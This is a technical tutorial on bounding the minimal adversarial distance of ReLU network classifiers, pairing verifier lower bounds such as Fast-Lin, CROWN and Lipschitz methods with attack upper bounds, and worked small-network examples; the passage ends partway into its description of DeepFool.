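# Bracketing the minimal adversarial distance: certified lower bounds, attack upper bounds and the gap between them

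## The distance to be bracketed and why it is seldom known exactly

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each of a fixed number of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural network classifiers can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still change their prediction when someone alters an input slightly, sometimes by less than a person would notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the prediction, and it measures how robust the classifier is at that input. Usually nobody can compute this distance exactly for networks of practical size, but two kinds of program can bound it. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example lies within some radius of the input, and an attack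 gives an upper bound by finding an adversarial example.

### ReLU networks and norms

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which pass their input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the scores) takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLU leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into zero; Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call these the active and inactive cases. The last layer computes the scores without a ReLU. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is a linear function of the input, so it divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one.

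The size of a perturbation δ, the vector added to the input, depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The points within a given distance of an input form a ball around it, which in two dimensions is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. Radii in different norms are not comparable. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm 0.1, ℓ2 norm 2.8 and ℓ1 norm 78.4.

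### The distance and its two bounds

For a given classifier, input x0 and norm, the minimal adversarial distance r* is the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Strictly, it is an infimum, because two classes tie on the decision boundary and the prediction changes just beyond it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this distance the minimum adversarial distortion. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) calls it the robust radius and uses "certified radius" for a lower bound on it. Some authors instead define r* as the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction differ from the true label. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), does this, so an input that the network already gets wrong is adversarial at distance zero. The two definitions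 agree wherever the original prediction is right.

The margin of the predicted class c over a rival class j is the difference of their scores, g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction stays the same while every margin is positive and changes when any margin falls below zero. To find out whether a ball of radius ε contains an adversarial example, one can therefore look for the smallest margin in the ball and check its sign. The radius ε is called the perturbation budget.

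A certified lower bound, r_low, is a radius within which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists. Every perturbation that changes the prediction is then larger than r_low, and this holds for the smallest one too, so r_low ≤ r*. An attack upper bound, r_up, is the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack has actually found. The smallest one that exists cannot be larger than that, so r* ≤ r_up. Hence

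r_low ≤ r* ≤ r_up.

The ratio r_up / r_low is the interval ratio. It equals 1 when the bounds meet, and in that case r* is known exactly.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that an attack that finds nothing at radius ε does not show that the model is safe there. When a verifier fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the verifier's analysis may be too loose. Only a complete verifier, which settles every query correctly if given enough time, rules out the second explanation. At a given budget, some inputs therefore remain undecided, meaning that they are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

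An attacker may want to change the prediction to any other class or to one chosen class. The untargeted distance, r* as defined above, corresponds to the first aim. The targeted distance to class j is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes j the prediction. The untargeted distance is therefore the minimum of the targeted distances over all other classes.

Verifiers usually bound the radius at which j overtakes c, where the margin over j reaches zero. This condition is slightly weaker than j coming first, since a third class may by then be ahead of both. The bound is still valid for the targeted distance because j cannot come first without overtaking c. The prediction changes as soon as any class overtakes c, so the minimum over rivals is still r*. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, get their untargeted lower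 bound this way, from one targeted bound per rival.

The choice of target affects published figures. For a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report an average certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.018 when the target is the runner-up class, 0.022 for a random class and 0.024 for the least likely one. An average over random targets is not a bound on the average r*.

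### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x1 − x2). Class A has the constant score 1, and class B has the sum of the two neurons as its score. The margin of A over B is

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2).

At x0 = (0, 0), both neurons output zero, the margin is 1, and the prediction is A. A has only one rival class, so the targeted and untargeted distances are equal.

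In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball of radius ε around x0 is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε. Within this square, the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative. A neuron with this property is called unstable, and two unstable neurons leave four combinations of signs to consider.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| > 0 | ≤ 0 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε, at (ε, ε) |
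| ≤ 0 | > 0 | 1 − x1 + x2 | 1 − 2ε, at (ε, −ε) |
| > 0 | > 0 | 1 − 2x1 | 1 − 2ε, at (ε, 0) |

The smallest margin in the ball is 1 − 2ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1/2 and is negative beyond, so r* = 1/2. (The whole right-hand edge of the square attains the minimum, so an attack has plenty of places to end up.)

Someone who did not know the exact distance could still bracket it. The point (0.6, 0) has margin −0.2, so an attack that finds it gives r_up = 0.6. A proof that the square of radius 0.3 is safe gives r_low = 0.3. The interval ratio is then 2, but one cannot tell from the two bounds alone which is closer to the true distance.

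### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The hand solution dealt with one small linear problem for each combination of active and inactive neurons. Two neurons make four combinations. A network with n neurons can have 2^n, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Exact solvers avoid most of these cases in practice, but there is good reason to think that no method avoids exponential growth on every network.

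Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains a point where j overtakes c is a problem of this kind. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves such a problem in all cases.

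Their proof turns logic into a network. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then a single ReLU can test a clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3, because

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these values over n clauses reaches n only if every clause holds. Anyone who could decide whether the network can output n could thus solve 3-SAT. (Further ReLUs force the real-valued inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.)

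Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the argument, including a missing bound on how many digits a satisfying input might need. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. But it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, which is why the two-neuron network was easy to solve.

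Computing r* is at least as hard as deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget ε, since r* determines the answer for every ε. An exact solver for this decision problem can narrow down r* by repeatedly halving the range of ε.

The result also helps explain why upper bounds are easier to verify than lower bounds. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it and looking at the prediction. A lower bound requires proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Nobody has found a way to prove this comparably briefly for every network, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

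One might settle for an approximation. For the ℓ1 norm, Weng and colleagues show that even this is hard: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. A simplified version, in which inputs can only be 0 or 1, carries the idea:

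- Each set becomes an input, which starts at 0. Choosing the set means switching its input to 1, which adds exactly 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation.
- Each element becomes a hidden neuron, which turns on when at least one of the sets containing that element is switched on. The formula is the one that tests a clause in the 3-SAT proof.
- The output becomes positive only when all the element neurons are on.

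The size of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that flips the output then equals the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, so the smallest perturbation is too. For real-valued inputs, the proof needs an extra step to prevent the attacker from selecting sets partially.

If a polynomial-time verifier and a polynomial-time attack together guaranteed an interval ratio below that factor on every network, the lower bound alone would approximate r* within the same factor, which the theorem rules out. So no such pair can guarantee a narrow ℓ1 interval for every network. The theorem describes how the factor grows with the number of neurons and doesn't give a value for any particular network, but for scale, ln n is about 9.2 at 10,000 neurons. Li and colleagues state the barrier for certified radii in general,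 but Weng and colleagues prove it only for ℓ1.

### What this says about ordinary networks

A worst-case theorem means that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but these may not include the networks people train. The networks in these proofs are built to encode logic formulas and covering problems, not trained for tasks such as reading digits. Katz and colleagues themselves expected performance in practice to be "quite reasonable", and their exact solver, Reluplex, proved several properties of a family of 45 networks built for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Each of these networks has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

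Exact distances were harder to compute for image classifiers. Weng and colleagues could run Reluplex only on MNIST classifiers with fewer than about 100 neurons. They obtained exact ℓ∞ distances for networks with two or three layers of 20 neurons, but not for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

Solvers have improved since, and theorists have continued to ask whether the hardness depends on something that real networks lack, such as exact coincidences among the weights, which training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this by adding a little random noise to every weight of a worst-case network. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, still no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even with one hidden layer. Exact coincidences therefore do not fully explain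 the hardness, though Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Another candidate is the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. They show that, if 3-SAT requires exponential time, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The expression gives 4 for the two-neuron network, which is the number of cases in the table, but an MNIST image has d = 784.

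An annual competition tests how well tools can verify trained networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an edition in which a typical task consists of a network, one image, one budget ε and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers have no answer key because the correct answers are generally not known beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) summarises the next edition, which again compared tools on scalability and speed. Because each robustness task fixes ε in advance, a correct answer shows only on which side of that ε r* lies.

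## Computing the lower bound with Fast-Lin and CROWN

A fast verifier can test many budgets on the same input, and the largest budget it certifies is a lower bound on r*. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed it into CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

Both algorithms use bound propagation. At each budget, they construct a linear function of the input that lies on or below the margin everywhere in the ball, and compute its smallest value there. If this value is positive, the margin is positive throughout the ball and the budget is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the linear function may lie far below the margin.

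### The smallest value of a linear function over a ball

Take a linear function a·x + c, where a is a vector of coefficients. At the perturbed input x0 + δ its value is a·x0 + c + a·δ, and only the last term depends on the perturbation. How far δ can push this term down depends on the norm:

- In the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate can change by up to ε. The worst perturbation moves each one by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the value by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.
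- In the ℓ2 norm, the worst perturbation points directly against a and lowers the value by ε times the Euclidean length of a.
- In the ℓ1 norm, the worst perturbation spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, and lowers the value by ε times that coefficient.

One formula covers all three. Over the ℓp ball of radius ε around x0, the function ranges from

a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖_q to a·x0 + c + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

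The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. Because of this formula, neither algorithm needs an optimisation solver.

### Replacing each ReLU by two lines

Let z be the input to a hidden neuron and h = max(0, z) its output. In the first hidden layer, z is a linear function of x, so the dual-norm formula gives its exact lower limit l and upper limit u over the ball. The limits sort the neurons into three groups:

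- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and h = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single line equals the ReLU on the whole interval.

Only the unstable neurons need a relaxation. For each of them, the algorithms enclose the ReLU between two lines:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ s·(z − l), where s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, which are 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The ReLU is convex, so it stays below this line in between. The lower line passes through the origin with slope a, and any a from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU for every z.

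Fast-Lin sets a = s, which makes the two lines parallel. Weng and colleagues chose this for speed. With equal slopes, the upper and lower bounds on a neuron deeper in the network have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants, so the algorithm computes one matrix of coefficients per layer instead of two.

### Carrying the lines back to the input

The margin over a rival class is a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer, g = v·h + c. Here v is the predicted class's vector of weights minus the rival's, and c is the corresponding difference of constants. To get a lower bound on g, the algorithm replaces each term v_i h_i by something that is never larger. The sign of v_i determines which line does this, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it:

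- If v_i ≥ 0, use the lower line: v_i h_i ≥ v_i a_i z_i.
- If v_i < 0, use the upper line: v_i h_i ≥ v_i s_i (z_i − l_i).

The bound is now linear in the neurons' inputs z_i. Each z_i is itself a linear function of the layer before, z_i = W_i·h′ + b_i, where h′ holds that layer's outputs, W_i the weights into neuron i and b_i its constant. Substituting this gives a new bound v′·h′ + c′, with

v′ = Σ v_i d_i W_i

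c′ = c + Σ v_i d_i b_i − Σ v_i s_i l_i.

The slope d_i is 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and a_i or s_i for an unstable one, depending on which line the algorithm used. The last sum runs only over unstable neurons with v_i < 0. In each of its terms, v_i and l_i are both negative, so the term lowers the bound by |v_i| s_i |l_i|. These terms appear because the upper line does not pass through the origin.

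The new bound has the same form as the old one but is one layer closer to the input. The algorithm repeats this step, checking the signs again at each layer, until the bound depends only on x. It then applies the dual-norm formula.

This requires l and u for every hidden neuron, but z is a linear function of x only in the first hidden layer. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore treat each deeper neuron's input as the output of a shorter network and run the same procedure on it twice, once for l and once for u. They work through the layers in order because the limits for each layer depend on those for earlier layers. The limits are exact in the first hidden layer but usually too wide in later ones, and they get wider with depth because each layer builds on earlier approximations.

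### The two-neuron network

In the network from the previous section, the hidden neurons have inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the margin at x0 = (0, 0) is g = 1 − h1 − h2. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each input ranges from l = −2ε to u = 2ε, so both neurons are unstable and s = 2ε/4ε = 1/2. Both have the weight −1 in the margin, which calls for the upper line:

h1 ≤ z1/2 + ε and h2 ≤ z2/2 + ε.

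Hence

g ≥ 1 − (z1 + z2)/2 − 2ε = 1 − x1 − 2ε.

The smallest value of x1's term over the square is −ε, so the certified margin is 1 − 3ε, which is positive for every ε below 1/3. Fast-Lin therefore gives r_low = 1/3, while the true distance is r* = 1/2. CROWN also gives 1/3, because it differs from Fast-Lin only in the lower lines, which this calculation doesn't use.

Carrying the lines all the way back to the input gives a better lower bound than using a separate range for each neuron. The ranges alone, 0 to 2ε for both h1 and h2, give g ≥ 1 − 4ε and certify only 1/4. The lines certify more because x2 enters the two neurons with opposite signs and cancels when the algorithm adds the lines. Separate ranges omit this shared dependence on x2.

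### Searching for the largest certified radius

In this small example, one can solve for the radius directly. In larger networks, the lines depend on l and u, which depend on ε through all the earlier layers, and nobody has a usable formula for the radius at which the certified margin reaches zero. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore search for it by bisection. They pick a value of ε and recompute every bound from the first layer to the margin. If the certified margin is positive, they try a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one.

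Starting from the range 0 to 1, the two-neuron network gives the following checks.

| ε tried | Certified margin, 1 − 3ε | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

If the search stopped here, r_low would be 0.3125, the largest value that passed. The midpoint of the remaining range could not serve as r_low because no check has certified it. Weng and colleagues allowed up to 15 steps, enough to shrink a range by a factor of about 33,000.

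The untargeted bound requires repeating the search for every rival class. This takes little extra computation because the limits on the hidden neurons do not depend on the rival class and can be reused.

In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) run this kind of procedure under encryption, using numbers of limited precision. They warn that rounding errors grow on the way back through the layers and can flip the sign of a margin close to zero. This matters for bisection because it ends where the certified margin is barely positive. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is more precise than theirs, but anyone who needs a strict proof should still control the rounding or report a slightly smaller radius whose margin is well above zero.

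### CROWN's choice of lower line

CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but chooses the lower line's slope a separately, with a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. For an unstable neuron with l = −3 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 3)/4 in both algorithms. Fast-Lin's lower line is z/4, while CROWN's is the constant 0, since 1 < 3.

| z | ReLU | Upper line | Fast-Lin's lower line | CROWN's lower line |
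|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Fast-Lin allows the neuron an output of −0.75, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN's line is exact where the neuron is off, which is three quarters of the interval, but is looser than Fast-Lin's where the neuron is on.

Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which for slope a is

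a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2.

For this neuron, the area is 1.5 with Fast-Lin's slope of 1/4 and 0.5 with CROWN's slope of 0. The area is linear in a, so its minimum is always at a = 0 or a = 1, depending on whether |l| or u is larger. In the first hidden layer, the interval is centred on the neuron's input at x0, so CROWN gives an unstable neuron slope 1 if it is on at x0 and slope 0 if it is off.

The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, if a network has a single input x, with x0 = 0, ε = 2 and a margin of 0.5 + max(0, x − 1), the neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1, as in the table. The neuron's weight is positive, so the lower line applies. Fast-Lin gives a certified margin of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the proof fails. CROWN gives 0.5, which is the true minimum.

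However, a smaller area does not guarantee a better final bound. The two-neuron network shows this if we add a second hidden layer with a neuron whose input is h1 + h2. This input is never negative, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Fast-Lin's lower lines give h1 + h2 ≥ (z1 + z2)/2 = x1, so its lower limit is −ε. For CROWN, every slope leaves the same area because u = |l|, and the rule picks slope 1. This gives h1 + h2 ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1, with a looser lower limit of −2ε. Slope 0 would have given the correct limit, 0. Both algorithms therefore classify the neuron as unstable, although it is never off. Later methods such as α-CROWN, which *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) summarises, tune each lower slope between 0 and 1 by gradient ascent.

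In layers after the first, a small increase in ε can make u exceed |l|, or the reverse, and so switch a slope between 0 and 1. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that a minor change in a neuron's limits can therefore change the output bounds a lot. The true smallest margin cannot rise as the ball grows, but the certified margin may jump up. After a failed check, bisection might then try only smaller radii and miss a larger one that would have passed. The radius it returns is still valid, since a proof for a ball covers every smaller ball inside it.

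### What CROWN gains and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the fully connected networks that Weng and colleagues had trained, using the same 100 test images and random target classes. The table gives the average certified radii for two of the larger networks, one for MNIST digits and the other for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain |
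|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% |
| | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% |
| | ℓ1 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% |
| | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.09 | 26% |

On a two-layer MNIST network, the gain was only 8 to 9 per cent. A small gain is consistent with the procedure, because with a single hidden layer the limits on the neurons are exact under either algorithm, and CROWN can improve only the last step. In a deeper network, better lower lines also tighten the limits on later neurons, which makes those neurons' lines tighter.

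For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes O(m²n³) time, which is polynomial, unlike the worst case of an exact solver. To carry the bounds for a whole layer back across one earlier layer, it multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. The bounds for layer k cross about k layers, so bounding all m layers takes on the order of m² such multiplications. In the ℓ∞ norm, CROWN averaged 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network in the table and 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, using a single processor thread. Across the six rows, it took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, since different slopes require separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds.

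Zhang and colleagues also extended the method beyond ReLUs. The argument about signs works for any activation function that two lines can enclose, and for smooth functions such as the sigmoid they use tangents and chords. The version for smooth functions took about 20 per cent longer than the ReLU version. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to the building blocks of image classifiers, such as convolution, pooling and residual connections. A convolution is linear, so an ordinary weight matrix can represent it, but most of the entries are zero. CNN-Cert keeps the bounds in convolutional form and ran up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and up to 11 times faster than CROWN.

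A separate line of research, which calls the technique abstract interpretation, produced the same algorithms under the names DeepZ and DeepPoly. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that DeepZ's bounds are numerically identical to Fast-Lin's, and DeepPoly's to CROWN's. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as still among the most widely used certifiers of its kind, and calls the step back through the layers back-substitution. Anyone who compares published radii should check which lower line the program used, because the name CROWN is now used loosely. Song and colleagues, for example, attribute to CROWN Fast-Lin's strategy, in which both lines have slope u/(u − l).

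### Bounding the margin instead of two scores

To show that class A stays ahead of class B, one can either compare a lower bound on A's score with an upper bound on B's, or compute a lower bound on the margin directly, as in the procedure above. Weng and colleagues recommend bounding the margin.

The advantage does not appear in the two-neuron network, because A's score is constant. Suppose we add the first neuron's output, h1, to both scores, so that A scores 1 + h1 and B scores 2h1 + h2. The margin is still 1 − h1 − h2, so the classifier's predictions do not change and bounding the margin directly still certifies 1/3.

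With separate bounds, Fast-Lin's lower line for A gives

1 + h1 ≥ 1 + z1/2 ≥ 1 − ε,

and its upper lines for B give

2h1 + h2 ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 3ε = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 3ε ≤ 5ε.

The difference between the bounds is 1 − 6ε, and the certified radius falls by half, to 1/6. The bound on A reaches its minimum at (−ε, −ε) and the bound on B reaches its maximum at (ε, ε), but no single input can be at both corners. Bounding the scores separately also allows the same neuron, h1, to be low in one score and high in the other. Subtracting the scores before bounding them cancels the shared part of h1 and avoids both errors.

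### The same computation from a dual problem

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, reached the same computation from a different starting point. They wanted to train networks to be provably robust, and for this they needed a bound cheap enough to recompute throughout training. For each unstable neuron, they allow every pair (z, h) that satisfies

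h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ s·(z − l).

These pairs form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the interval. Fast-Lin's parallel lines enclose a larger region that contains this triangle. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Standard solvers can handle such a program, but it has a variable for each neuron, and Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to solve one for every image and every rival class.

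Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a value no larger than the original minimum, so we can get a valid lower bound without solving the dual. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual here has the structure of a backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients in training. Each unstable neuron contributes one free number between 0 and 1. They set this number to u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear.

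Weng and colleagues point out that the resulting layer-by-layer procedure is the same as their own. The free number is the slope of the lower line, which Fast-Lin sets to u/(u − l). CROWN's slopes of 0 and 1 are also allowed. The dual gives a second proof that the bound is valid for any slopes from 0 to 1. It also shows how far better slopes can improve the bound, because for given limits on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program.

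Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's bounds with those obtained by solving this linear program. On the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0308 with Fast-Lin, 9 per cent below the 0.0339 obtained with the linear program. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 21 seconds for the linear program.

### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

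An older approach bounds how fast the margin can change. If moving the input by a distance t within some ball never changes the margin by more than L·t, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin on that ball. A perturbation then needs a norm of at least g(x0)/L to bring the margin from g(x0) down to zero. If L holds only within radius ε, the certified radius is the smaller of g(x0)/L and ε.

The simplest way to find L is to multiply the operator norms of the weight matrices. Weng and colleagues trace this idea to 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the product limits how much the network can stretch a perturbation. This L holds for every input, so one computation per network is enough.

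The ℓ∞ operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The first layer of the two-neuron network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The margin's weights (−1, −1) also have norm 2. Hence L = 2 · 2 = 4, and the certified radius is 1/4.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues presented together with Fast-Lin, computes a smaller L that holds only inside the ball. It begins by running Fast-Lin to find out which neurons are unstable. Within each linear region, the gradient of the margin depends only on which neurons are on. With one hidden layer, its k-th component is

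Σ over always-on neurons of v_i W_ik + Σ over unstable neurons of t_i v_i W_ik,

where W_ik is the weight from input k to neuron i and each t_i is either 0 or 1. There are too many combinations of the t_i to try them all, but the extremes of a single component are easy to find. Switching on only the unstable neurons with positive terms gives the largest value, and switching on only those with negative terms gives the smallest. Fast-Lip does this for each component, keeps the larger absolute value, and takes the dual norm of the resulting vector as L. For deeper networks, it repeats the calculation layer by layer.

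In the two-neuron network, the gradient is (−t1 − t2, −t1 + t2). Its first component is at most 2 in absolute value and its second at most 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is ℓ1, so L = 3 and Fast-Lip certifies 1/3. It misses the true distance because the first component reaches 2 only when both neurons are on, while the second reaches 1 only when exactly one is. Checking the combinations one by one gives L = 2 and the exact answer, 1/2. (A related method, CLEVER, estimates L from samples and so does not give a certified bound.)

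The ranking of these methods depends on the norm. For the two-neuron network, the same calculations in the other norms give the following certified radii.

| Norm | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin and CROWN | True distance r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.414 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the ℓ2 norm, the crudest method happens to be exact and the line-based algorithms give the loosest bounds. On trained networks, the line-based algorithms usually give tighter bounds than the crudest method, as Zhang and colleagues' averages for random targets show, but there are exceptions.

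| Network | Norm | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.177 | 0.0649 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | below 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

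In the ℓ∞ norm, the product of operator norms gives a nearly useless bound beyond two layers. Each factor sums the absolute weights into a single neuron, and multiplying the factors assumes that the worst case can occur in every layer at once. With 1,024 weights per neuron, the product grows quickly. Wong and Kolter likewise found such layer-by-layer bounds to be many orders of magnitude worse than their own. In the ℓ2 norm, however, the product gives a bound close to Fast-Lin's on the four-layer MNIST network. When the target is the least likely class, its bound is 0.237, which is better than Fast-Lin's 0.207 but below CROWN's 0.251.

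Fast-Lip is the best of the four on the two-layer network in the ℓ1 norm but falls behind as networks get deeper. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the last few layers, where many neurons are likely to be unstable and Fast-Lip uses the worst case for each. The line-based bounds also shrink with depth, but more slowly. In their survey, Li and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear relaxation cannot certify any useful radius for networks of more than about ten layers.

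Each of these methods gives a valid lower bound, so one can run several on the same input and keep the largest result as r_low. Including the operator norms takes almost no extra computation, and Fast-Lip already needs Fast-Lin's limits on the hidden neurons.

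## Computing the upper bound with attacks

If the network's prediction at some input differs from its prediction at x0, the distance from x0 to that input is a valid upper bound r_up on r*. The input can come from a gradient method, a random guess or an adversarial example made for another network. A failed attack gives no bound. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that if an attack is weak and often fails, its upper bound may not be useful.

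Once an attack has found an adversarial point, bisecting the line segment between it and x0 often lowers the upper bound with little computation. In the two-neuron network, (0.8, 0) is adversarial, and testing (0.4, 0), (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.55, 0) in turn lowers r_up from 0.8 to 0.55. Bisection shortens the perturbation but doesn't change its direction, so the attack still has to find a good one.

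Most attacks use gradients to find the direction. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a benchmark of such attacks, sorts them into two families. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Fixed-budget attacks look for a misclassified point inside a ball of given radius, so getting a small r_up requires running them at several radii.

### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

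If the margin were a linear function g(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point of the decision boundary in the ℓ2 norm would be the orthogonal projection of x0 onto it, at distance g(x0)/‖w‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula to a network as if it were linear, and repeat it because it is not:

1. At the current point, compute the margin over each rival class and the gradient of that margin.
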